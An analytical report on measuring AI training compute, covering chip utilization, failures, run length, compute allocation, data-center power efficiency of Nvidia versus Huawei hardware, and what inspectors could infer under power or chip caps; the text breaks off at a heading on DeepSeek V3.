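A single modern accelerator would need more than 200 years to train a model as large as current open-weight releases, so developers split the work across thousands. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes three ways ByteDance does this, all of which make chips wait for data from other chips. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the same model, process different text and then exchange results to keep the copies identical. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, so the chips with later layers sit idle until they receive output from earlier ones. In tensor parallelism, several chips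 share a single matrix multiplication and then combine their results.

The waiting grows with the size of the cluster. ByteDance trained a test model of 175 billion parameters on Nvidia A100 chips, keeping the amount of text per step fixed. Going from 3,072 chips to 12,288 lowered utilization from 59.1% to 55.2%, so four times the chips trained the model 3.7 times as fast. With Nvidia's open-source software, the same increase lowered utilization from 48.7% to 41.2%.

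Slow machines slow down the rest, because the others must wait for them each time they exchange data. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of their machines were substantially slower than the others, which explained why identical jobs ran at different speeds on different days.

Limited memory also slows training. A chip has to keep intermediate results from the first half of a training step for the second half. If they don't fit, it discards some and recalculates them later, and this repeated work doesn't count as useful FLOP. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the company's own Ascend chips. The engineers recomputed only selected results and temporarily moved others to the host computer's memory, which raised utilization by 15.8% relative to the baseline. They then overlapped communication with computation, sped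 up the host processors that issue work to the chips, and merged small operations into larger ones. Together the changes raised utilization by 58.7%, from 18.9% to 30.0%.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and a chip with popular experts delays the rest. Huawei gained about 10% by moving experts between chips during training. The problem persists on newer Ascend systems. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) studies further training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's 384-chip system. It lists traffic between experts as one of the three main strains, along with the size of the model's stored state and an irregular form of attention that needs specially written code.

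### Published figures

| Developer and model | Type | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and partners, test with 1 trillion parameters (2021) | dense | 3,072 Nvidia A100 | 52% |
| ByteDance, test with 175 billion parameters | dense | 12,288 Nvidia A100 | 55.2% |
| Meta, Llama 3.1-405B | dense | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE | mixture of experts | about 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% |
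| Reflection AI, Beam | mixture of experts | 6,144 Nvidia GB300 | 21% steady, 18% average |

The 2021 figure comes from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, gives an unusually complete account of how the company used its chips.

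The table can't rank countries, because two of its five entries, including the highest, are short tests rather than production runs, and the models differ. ByteDance reached higher utilization on Nvidia chips than Meta did, but with an easier model and an older chip. Huawei's figure is higher than Reflection's, although Huawei had the weaker hardware. The two companies count differently, so this doesn't show that Ascends are easier to run at high utilization.

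### How the accounting changes the result

Nobody counts the operations in a training run one by one. Engineers measure how many tokens per second the cluster processes and multiply by a formula for the FLOP each token should need. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the version that Google introduced with its PaLM model:

> FLOP per token = 6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

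The first term is six operations per parameter. The second is the computation used for attention, where L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (the parts of each layer that compare tokens with one another), Q the size of each head and T the sequence length. The second term adds about 3% in ByteDance's test, but it can be a large part of the total for a sparse model trained on long sequences.

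Reflection leaves out the second term and counts only the parameters that are active for each token. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes software for training on Ascend chips, also counts only active experts but includes half of the attention term, because each token is compared only with earlier ones.

Huawei's reported throughput implies a lower utilization than the 30.0% it published. The Pangu model has 39 billion active parameters, and the cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. By Reflection's rule that is 6 × 39 × 10^9 × 1.46 × 10^6, or about 3.4 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s. Huawei's paper refers to the Ascend 910B, which peaks at 390 TFLOPS in FP16, about half the rate of a 910C. Six thousand of them peak at 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so utilization was about 15%, half the published figure. The most likely reason for the difference is that Huawei counted attention, and possibly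 other work that Reflection omits. Under the same rule, the Ascend run's utilization is below Reflection's 21%, which widens the gap in useful work per chip. A GB300 has 5.8 times the 16-bit peak of a 910B, but it did about 8 times the useful work in these two runs. This comparison uses only one run for each chip, and the runs were eighteen months apart.

Utilization also depends on which peak rate is used as the denominator. Reflection divides by the GB300's 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOPS. Dividing by the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, would halve the same run's utilization to 10.5%. Multiplying a published utilization by a peak rate therefore gives the correct throughput only if both use the same number format. *HyperParallel-FSDP* uses a peak of about 353 TFLOPS per chip on Huawei's newer system, less than half the 780 TFLOPS of a 910C, so "chip" there probably means one of the two dies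 in a package.

Higher utilization does not always mean a better run. ByteDance raised utilization by 17.6 percentage points on 256 chips, but 5.6 of those points came from changing the model's architecture to suit the hardware. Huawei could have sped up training by dropping tokens whenever an expert was overloaded, but in its tests this discarded about 8% of the tokens in the large model and made a smaller one measurably worse, so it kept every token and accepted slower training.

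Utilization has no clear upward trend. *Megatron-LM* already reached 30% on a single chip in 2019. Epoch AI finds growth of about 1.1× a year, but this estimate uses only 22 models and its interval includes no growth. Better software raises utilization, while larger clusters and sparser models lower it.

### Failures and restarts

Utilization covers only the time a run is working. Large runs also stop often, because one failed part usually halts the whole job. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B, or about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware caused 78% of them, and Meta still kept its effective training time above 90%. The same paper reports 97% for ByteDance over three months on 9,600 chips. Chips can also silently produce wrong results. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions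 in those 54 days to such errors, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

Reflection did worse, with 77.0% of its 21.9-day pretraining going into steps that survived into the final model. The job recovered from 103 failures, and the cluster did other work for 1.7 days. After a typical failure, the first new training step came 9.7 minutes later, and the cluster took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed. The job crashed again before regaining full speed on 19 occasions. Engineers then fixed several faults together, and the productive share rose to 92.3% over the last fifth of the steps.

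Reflection's figures make it possible to test the identity on a real run, because the company published both the model's size and the cluster's performance. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

> From the model: 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
>
> From the chips: 6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.18 × 0.77 × 1.89 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The two results agree to within 9%. Running at full speed without interruption, the chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in the same time, about eight times as many as they did. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates would have had to guess that factor.

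The number of chips used for training can be smaller than the number installed. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares that ran less important jobs. The 6,144 chips it used therefore occupied 96 racks, which contained 6,912 chips in total.

Interruptions could limit utilization more as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, a network link would fail within the first half hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. A cluster that stopped at every failure and needed an hour to recover would hardly make progress. Companies that run clusters of this size must have found ways to keep training through faults, but they publish little about how well these methods work. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites research in which failures slowed training by up to 43%.

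### Length of the run

A developer with few chips can reach the same training FLOP as one with many by training for longer. At 40% utilization, 16,384 H100s need about 68 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1-405B, or 75 days if 10% of the time is lost. The 54 days over which Meta recorded interruptions must therefore cover only part of the run.

Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by 1.2× a year since 2010 among notable models, and by 1.53× a year since 2018 among the models with the most training compute.

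There is an economic limit to this, because methods and hardware improve while a run is under way. Suppose a run must end on a given date. A developer who starts later has less time but can use better chips and a better recipe. If a month of computing becomes more effective at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years achieves

> effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. With hardware that gives 1.4 times more FLOP per dollar each year and methods that need three times less, g is ln(4.2), or 1.44, and the best length is about eight months. If methods improve 6× a year, it is less than six months. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run with a similar model of opportunity costs, which also allows for growing training budgets.

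The argument assumes that better chips will be available later. A country cut off from them by export controls benefits from waiting only through better methods. If methods improve 3× a year, its best run length rises to about eleven months. A developer under a legal limit on its chips would be in the same position. An inspector who assumes 90 days because past runs took about that long could underestimate such a developer's possible training FLOP by a factor of three or four.

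### Experiments, final runs and users

Few companies devote all their chips to one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three developers' research computing went into the runs that produced released models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

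| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies' prospectuses give the total but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu took the training FLOP of each released model, matching a year's spending with the models released about a quarter later, and converted it into dollars:

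> cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimates assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour and pretraining utilization of 15–35%. This utilization is lower than the usual assumption because the companies' H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, have slower links between chips. Raising utilization from 15% to 35% cuts the estimated cost of a run by more than half, so the shares have wide error bars. The range for reinforcement learning is even less settled, since the main text gives 5–20% and the appendix gives 1–10%.

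MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

All three shares measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because they involve more waiting, failed jobs and debugging. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Even so, most of the chips' time at all three companies went to work other than training the released model.

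Three companies are too few to show whether companies behind the frontier spend more of their budget on final runs. They might, because they can copy what already works and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

OpenAI's 2024 budget for serving users was an estimated $2 billion, on top of the $5 billion for research, which would bring final training runs down to about 7% of the company's computing. These figures are two years old, and comparable ones for other developers are scarce.

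Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving, because generating the model's attempts is inference. Reflection ran its main reinforcement learning for about four weeks on some 10,500 GB300s, more than it had used for pretraining, and around 80% of them were generating attempts rather than updating the model. A monitor who classified chips by workload could easily conclude that most of that cluster was serving customers.

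Allocation can also change quickly. Reflection's scheduling software ranks all jobs and pauses or moves the less important ones when a more important job needs chips. A company could use such software to shift its fleet from experiments to a single large run.

### Idle capacity

The chips may also sit idle. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese news outlets, reported that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and companies with little experience of AI had rushed to build data centers, often far from customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some centers were running at 20–30% of capacity and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus.

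The plan to sell surplus capacity suggests that officials accepted there was a surplus, but its size is uncertain. The 80% figure applies only to new capacity and is the top of a range. Official Chinese totals count installed capacity, so they cannot be used to check it. Utilization in these reports also means the share of chips in use, which is different from the share of peak FLOP/s that a training run achieves, so a fully rented center can still run at 20% of peak.

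Chinese model developers complained of a chip shortage in the same period. Both can be true if the unused centers hold older or mixed chips with slow connections, which are of little use for training a large model. In that case, a national chip count overstates what the country's leading developers can use.

Chips can also sit idle before they are installed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. Such chips appear in sales figures but compute nothing until they have power. Nothing public shows how many there were or how long they sat unused.

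### How much of the growth chip count captures

Over several years, growth in training FLOP comes from more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors, using the models with the most training compute since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in the run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
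| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth rates, since the factors multiply. Growth in the number of chips was the largest factor, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also notes, but it accounted for only about two-fifths of the growth in training FLOP. At these rates, the number of chips in the largest runs would rise 14-fold in five years. Training FLOP, whose growth Epoch measures directly at 4.17× a year, would rise more than a thousandfold.

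A count in H100-equivalents accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in training compute, more than a raw chip count does, because it includes chip speed. The rest comes from longer runs, which hardware counts don't measure. The growth rates of chip count, chip speed and run length multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the measured 4.17×, because some models in the data lack a figure for one or more of these factors. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year.

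These trends concern the chips used for each training run. The number of chips a company owns could grow faster or slower, depending on how many it uses for experiments and for serving users.

### One fleet, many possible runs

An inspector has confirmed that a hypothetical company owns 100,000 Nvidia B200s. Each chip peaks at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the fleet could perform at most 7.1 × 10^27 operations in a year. The table applies this section's ranges to the four remaining terms. The allocation term includes the length of the run, because using half the fleet for a year takes the same chip time as using the whole fleet for six months.

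| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips in use | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Allocation to the largest run | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Productive share of the run's time | 77% | 90% | 97% |
| Utilization | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Training FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

The low column combines a half-empty Chinese data center with a company that trains several models and uses most of its chip time for experiments and serving users. The high column describes a company that stops nearly all other work for six months to train a dense model as efficiently as ByteDance did in its test. With the same chips, the first company barely exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the second reaches more than three times the FLOP of Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list.

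The two ends differ by a factor of about 140. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in training FLOP, that is about 19 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But all four terms are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, a more realistic spread is a factor of about 18, or about 11 ECI points.

Allocation contributes the most, with a factor of 10. Utilization and the share of chips in use contribute a factor of about 3.3 each, and the productive share only 1.3. An inspector could narrow the range for the share of chips in use by checking that the chips are drawing power, and the developer's engineers could supply the utilization. Allocation is harder to pin down because management can change it from week to week.

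With the same number of Ascend 910Cs, the ceiling would drop to 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year. Using the 15% utilization calculated for Huawei's Pangu run, and keeping the other middle values, gives about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the B200 fleet's middle figure. Most of that difference comes from the 910C's lower peak speed, and the rest from how well developers have used the chips so far.

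## Power: energy efficiency of American and Chinese data centers

Inspectors may never be able to confirm which chips a company owns, but they can estimate how much electricity its data centers could draw, because the substations, cooling equipment and backup generators are outside the buildings. To convert that estimate into a computing rate, they need to know the energy efficiency of the hardware inside, which differs between American and Chinese systems by a factor of two or more.

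### From a building to a computing rate

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organization estimates the capacity of sites it watches by satellite. Its analysts count the cooling units around a building and estimate each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. They then work inward to the chips:

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
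>
> Chips = IT power ÷ (rated watts per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
>
> Peak FLOP/s = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

IT power is the electricity that computing equipment draws. A chip's rated watts, or thermal design power, is the most heat its maker expects it to give off in sustained use. Server overhead adds the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the chip's server. IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, adds the power used by computing equipment outside the servers. If the whole site's power is known from a permit or substation, analysts divide it by the facility overhead to get IT power. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also remove.

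A 100 MW site with a facility overhead of 1.2 delivers about 83 MW to its computing equipment. An Nvidia H100 is rated at 700 W, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by 1.82 to cover all the other computing equipment, giving 1,274 W per chip. The site can therefore run about 65,400 H100s, with a combined peak of 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips account for only 46 of the 100 MW.

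This calculation requires the chip type, which satellite images don't show. If nobody has disclosed it, Epoch infers it from its estimates of which companies bought which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale.

The result is a maximum, and sites normally run below it. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A 100 MW site drawing 70 MW may have every rack running at moderate load or some racks switched off. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) defines rated efficiency as peak FLOP/s divided by peak power, and notes that efficiency in practice is achieved FLOP/s divided by average power. A run at 25% utilization on a system drawing 70% of its maximum power would achieve about a third of the rated FLOP per joule.

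### Errors in the estimate

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be twice or half what Epoch's model predicts. In practice the errors have been smaller, with the model's estimates falling between 77% and 118% of other estimates where Epoch had them to compare. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But Epoch tuned the model on some of the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

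Other evidence from outside can narrow the range of power estimates. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. But the analysts have to identify the equipment correctly. They first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external fans, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

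The method also works in China. Huawei is building a large campus for its own Ascend chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch estimated 286 MW for four buildings there, three of them operating. The site's substation has a capacity of 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW, so the highest of the three figures is about 30% above the lowest.

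### Facility overhead

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the industry's measure of facility overhead, the electricity that doesn't reach the computing equipment. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. By SemiAnalysis' rule of thumb, cooling takes 60–80% of the overhead, and most of the rest is lost in converting and distributing power.

| Sites | PUE | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers, 2025 | 1.09 | average over the year |
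| Specialized American AI data centers, 2023 | 1.14 | average |
| All American data centers, 2023 | 1.43 | average |
| Data centers of 30 MW or more, Uptime Institute | 1.44 | average |
| Huawei's Horinger campus | about 1.3 | calculated from Epoch's estimates |
| New high-density AI sites in China | 1.10–1.15 | target |

Comparable measurements for China are scarce. The Horinger value comes from dividing the 286 MW by Epoch's estimate of 216 MW of IT power for the same four buildings. It holds only if the 286 MW covers the whole facility, as the comparison with the substation suggests. The target comes from BestHub's *2026 Blueprint for Super‑Scale AI Compute Centers*, which doesn't show that any site has met it. The Chinese government also sets PUE standards for new data centers and promotes liquid cooling, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but the standards don't show what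 PUE those data centers achieve.

The published averages also understate the peak power a site needs. Cooling takes more electricity on hot days, so Epoch expects peak PUE to slightly exceed the annual average. It assumes a peak of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

PUE can also get worse when a site becomes more efficient, because operators normally count the fans inside servers as computing equipment. Suppose the servers at a site draw 80 MW, including 8 MW for fans, and cooling and losses add 16 MW, for a PUE of 1.2. If liquid cooling replaces the fans and nothing else changes, the servers draw 72 MW and the PUE rises to 1.22, even though the site's total draw falls from 96 MW to 88 MW.

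Even so, facility overhead matters much less than the choice of chip. Lowering PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 lets a site run 27% more chips on the same power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that better buildings have improved efficiency by less than 5% a year and that new chips account for nearly all the progress.

### Efficiency by chip generation

Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, doubling in efficiency every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, or FLOP per joule, in 16-bit arithmetic, counting only the chip's own power. MTIA, which Meta designed for its own use, reaches 2.1 × 10^12, so the most powerful chip isn't always the most efficient.

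The energy efficiency of whole systems has improved a little more slowly. Pilz and colleagues studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened between 2019 and 2025. FLOP/s per watt, counting the power used for cooling and networking, grew 1.34× a year (90% interval 1.25–1.43×). They also estimated that computing rate grew 2.5× a year and power 2.0×, which implies that efficiency grew 1.25× a year, at the bottom of that interval.

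Newer data on the largest single sites agree better with the chip trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year and power 2.3×, so efficiency has grown about 1.4× a year. Tracking only power would miss this efficiency growth, which compounds to more than fivefold in five years.

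Efficiency rises in steps as owners install new chips. SemiAnalysis puts the rated power of the chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems at 1,200 W. At 2,500 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, the chip reaches 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, about 1.5 times the H100's efficiency. This gain is smaller than the long-run trend implies for the two years between the chips, probably because Nvidia put much of the improvement into shorter number formats and faster memory.

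Epoch AI reports that Nvidia claims 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt for its next generation, Rubin. That figure must depend heavily on the workload, because Epoch's inference index rates one Rubin chip at 2.2 times a GB300. On that index, the gain per megawatt could exceed 2.2 times only if Rubin drew less power than the GB300.

### Nvidia's racks and Huawei's

Epoch could not find the rated power of some Chinese chips, so comparing complete systems is safer. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The peak rates below come from the makers' specifications, and the power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

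| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, 16-bit | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7× |
| System power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9× |
| Power per chip, with its share of the system | 2.0 kW | 1.5 kW | 0.7× |
| FLOP per joule at peak | 1.24 × 10^12 | 0.54 × 10^12 | 0.43× |
| Power per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 252 W | 455 W | 1.8× |
| Power per TB of memory | 10.5 kW | 11.4 kW | 1.1× |

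Per chip, Huawei's system draws less power than Nvidia's but does less than a third of the arithmetic, so it needs 2.3 times as much energy for each operation. SemiAnalysis' own article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives slightly larger ratios of 4.1 for system power and 2.5 for power per FLOP, so the estimates are accurate to perhaps 10%.

Part of the extra power goes to linking so many chips. Huawei uses 6,912 optical transceivers, devices that turn electrical signals into light, because its network spans many racks. Nvidia designed a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but dropped it, partly because the transceivers used too much power. The 910C also uses more energy because it is made with an older manufacturing process.

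The efficiency gap is smaller for memory bandwidth, the main limit on decode, than for arithmetic. Huawei uses 1.8 to 1.9 times as much power as Nvidia per unit of bandwidth. A power-based comparison that considers only arithmetic therefore overstates the gap between the two countries' data centers in serving users.

Huawei's newer Ascend 950 may not improve efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a new building at Horinger will open in early 2028 with room for 100,000 of these chips, and assumes it will be about 76% full, the reported rack occupancy in the area. The building would add 135 MW of IT power, or about 1.8 kW for each of 76,000 chips. At 1 PFLOPS per chip in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8), that is 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, compared with about 2.5 × 10^12 for the GB200 rack in the same format.

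### 100 MW of different hardware

The table shows how the computing capacity of the 100 MW site depends on the hardware that fills it. It assumes a facility overhead of 1.2 in every case, so only the hardware differs.

| Hardware | Chips that fit | Peak FLOP/s, 16-bit | Peak FLOP/s, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 65,400 | 6.5 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 41,400 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^20 |
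| Huawei Ascend 910C | 57,200 | 4.5 × 10^19 | 4.5 × 10^19 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 46,900 | not calculated | 4.7 × 10^19 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, a GB200 site has 1.6 times the computing rate of an H100 site with the same power and 2.3 times that of an Ascend 910C site. The H100 site, which uses older Nvidia hardware, is still 1.45 times as fast as the 910C site. A 910C site would need about 230 MW to match 100 MW of GB200s.

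The efficiency ratio between the GB200 and Huawei's chips doubles to about 4.5 when developers train in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support. The 950DT row is less certain than the others because Epoch projected the building's power before it had any chips. A higher facility overhead would widen the gap slightly. At an overhead of 1.4, the Ascend sites would have 14% fewer chips.

If both countries' developers used their chips equally well and trained the same way, a 2.3-fold difference in training FLOP would lead to a difference of about 3 ECI points, and a 4.5-fold difference to about 6. Lower utilization on Ascends could widen the FLOP difference. In the two published runs compared earlier, useful work was 21% of peak on Nvidia's GB300 and about 15% on Huawei's older 910B. At those rates, the 2.3-fold difference would grow to about 3.2-fold.

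Power is somewhat more informative than a chip count because faster chips draw more electricity. Across the four chips, the FP8 rate varies by a factor of 6.4 per chip and 4.6 per megawatt. A site that draws 100 MW could still have a peak FP8 rate from 4.5 × 10^19 to 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on its chips, and Rubin would raise the upper end.

The gap in energy efficiency between American and Chinese data centers can widen as sites grow. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and will have 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. Huawei's Horinger site has 81,000 on 170 MW, and Epoch projects that it will have 141,000 on 351 MW.

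| H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Now | 2028, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha | 840 | 2,290 |
| Huawei Horinger | 480 | 400 |

Google's computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold while its power grew by two-thirds. At Horinger, power would grow faster than computing capacity, so efficiency would fall. That decline comes partly from number formats, since Epoch's unit probably counts the 910C's 8-bit integer operations, which developers can't use for ordinary FP8 training. These estimates also can't independently confirm the efficiency gap, because Epoch bases them on assumptions about chips.

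### Who gains from a power cap

If two countries accept the same limit in megawatts, the one with more efficient chips gets more computing power. With 1 GW each, a country using 910Cs would have about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and one using GB200s would have about 1.0 × 10^21, or 2.2 times as much. A cap on the number of chips would put the country with weaker hardware at a greater disadvantage, because one GB200 chip has 3.2 times the 16-bit rate of a 910C. A cap in H100-equivalents would in principle treat the two fleets more evenly, but inspectors would have to know the chip types.

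The advantage would grow under a fixed power cap, since owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency improved 1.34× a year, five years of replacement would more than quadruple the computing rate at the same power. Replacing H100s with GB200s would give 1.6×. The country with less efficient chips could improve too, but only as fast as its manufacturers or imports allowed. Chips also tend to do more operations per joule at lower clock speeds, so an owner with spare chips could get more computing from a capped site by running more chips at lower speeds.

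Negotiators could offer the less efficient country a larger power allowance, such as 2.3 times as much if it used Huawei 910Cs and the other side used Nvidia GB200s. But if its developers then obtained GB200s, legally or by smuggling, they would have 2.3 times the other side's computing rate. Inspectors would therefore have to check chip types, which would remove much of the appeal of measuring power from outside.

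The level of the cap also matters. The 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026 would need roughly 2.5 GW of IT power, at 1.5 kW per 910C and 1.8 kW per 950, or about 3 GW with cooling. The 99 sites in Epoch's database, most of them American, have 20.4 GW of total capacity. A limit of 10 GW per country would constrain the United States immediately but leave room for three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. A limit of 1 GW would constrain both countries and favor the United States, which has Nvidia's chips.

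### What cheap electricity can and can't offset

Without a cap on power, a country can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. Matching the peak 16-bit performance of one GB200 rack takes about 230 Ascend 910Cs and about 190 kW more power than the rack uses. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity in parts of China cost $56 per MWh in 2025. At that price, the extra power would cost about $93,000 a year if the chips ran constantly, much less than the $3.9 million that SemiAnalysis estimates for a complete GB200 rack.

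China also has plenty of power. Patel and colleagues say that it has added generating capacity equal to the entire American grid since 2011, and conclude that its AI industry is limited by chips rather than electricity. Heffernan estimates in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the Huawei chips made since 2025 will be able to use at most about a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026. Heffernan, an investor, argues that energy will decide the contest, but his estimate undercuts that claim, because extra electricity adds no computing power without chips to use it.

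Each extra chip needs advanced silicon and memory, and Huawei cannot make enough of either. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Abundant power therefore removes the penalty for using inefficient chips but does not increase their number.

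In the United States, by contrast, power is scarcer than chips. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centers will be short of about 49 GW by 2028, and Microsoft has had chips waiting for buildings with power. Where power is scarce, owners have a reason to use it on their best chips, so power capacity tracks computing capacity fairly closely. Where chips are scarce, a data center may have far more power than its chips can use, so its capacity in megawatts overstates its computing rate.

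### What a monitor can learn from power

A data center's power capacity is a good indicator of its scale. A 300 MW site is hard to hide, and its maximum draw limits how many chips it can run. A monitor who assumes the site uses the most efficient hardware available can calculate an upper limit on its computing rate from its power. With GB200s, that limit is about 1 × 10^18 FLOP/s per megawatt in 16-bit arithmetic, and it rises with every new chip generation.

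Outside observation can also show whether a site is running. Epoch dated the opening of buildings at Horinger from the colored blur of turning fans in satellite images, water vapor above the cooling towers and parked cars. But these signs don't show how heavily the chips are used. Smaller sites are easier to miss, and Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30–79%.

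A data center's power draw gives very little information about what its chips are doing. The same racks can be busy training a model, running experiments or serving customers, and reinforcement learning consists largely of the same work as serving. A detailed record of the load might show the pauses when thousands of synchronized chips stop together during a large training run, but satellite images and building permits do not. It may also be unclear who is using the chips, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity under agreements that are often secret.

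The upper limit is also far above what developers have used for single models. Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned supercomputers with the computing rate that the largest training runs needed, assuming 40% utilization. From 2019 to 2025, the supercomputers consistently had about ten times the required rate. A monitor who assumed that the largest site was devoted to one model would have overestimated the model's training FLOP roughly tenfold, equivalent to about 9 ECI points. Monitors could instead underestimate training FLOP in future if developers split one run across several sites, which Pilz and colleagues expect as power becomes harder to find in one place.

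## DeepSeek's models as a test of each measure

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer Capital Management, publishes its models' parameters and sometimes the chips and hours used to train them. Few leading developers disclose as much. Outsiders can therefore compare the capability they would have expected from the compute with the actual capability of DeepSeek's three main releases, V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

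### V3's training run

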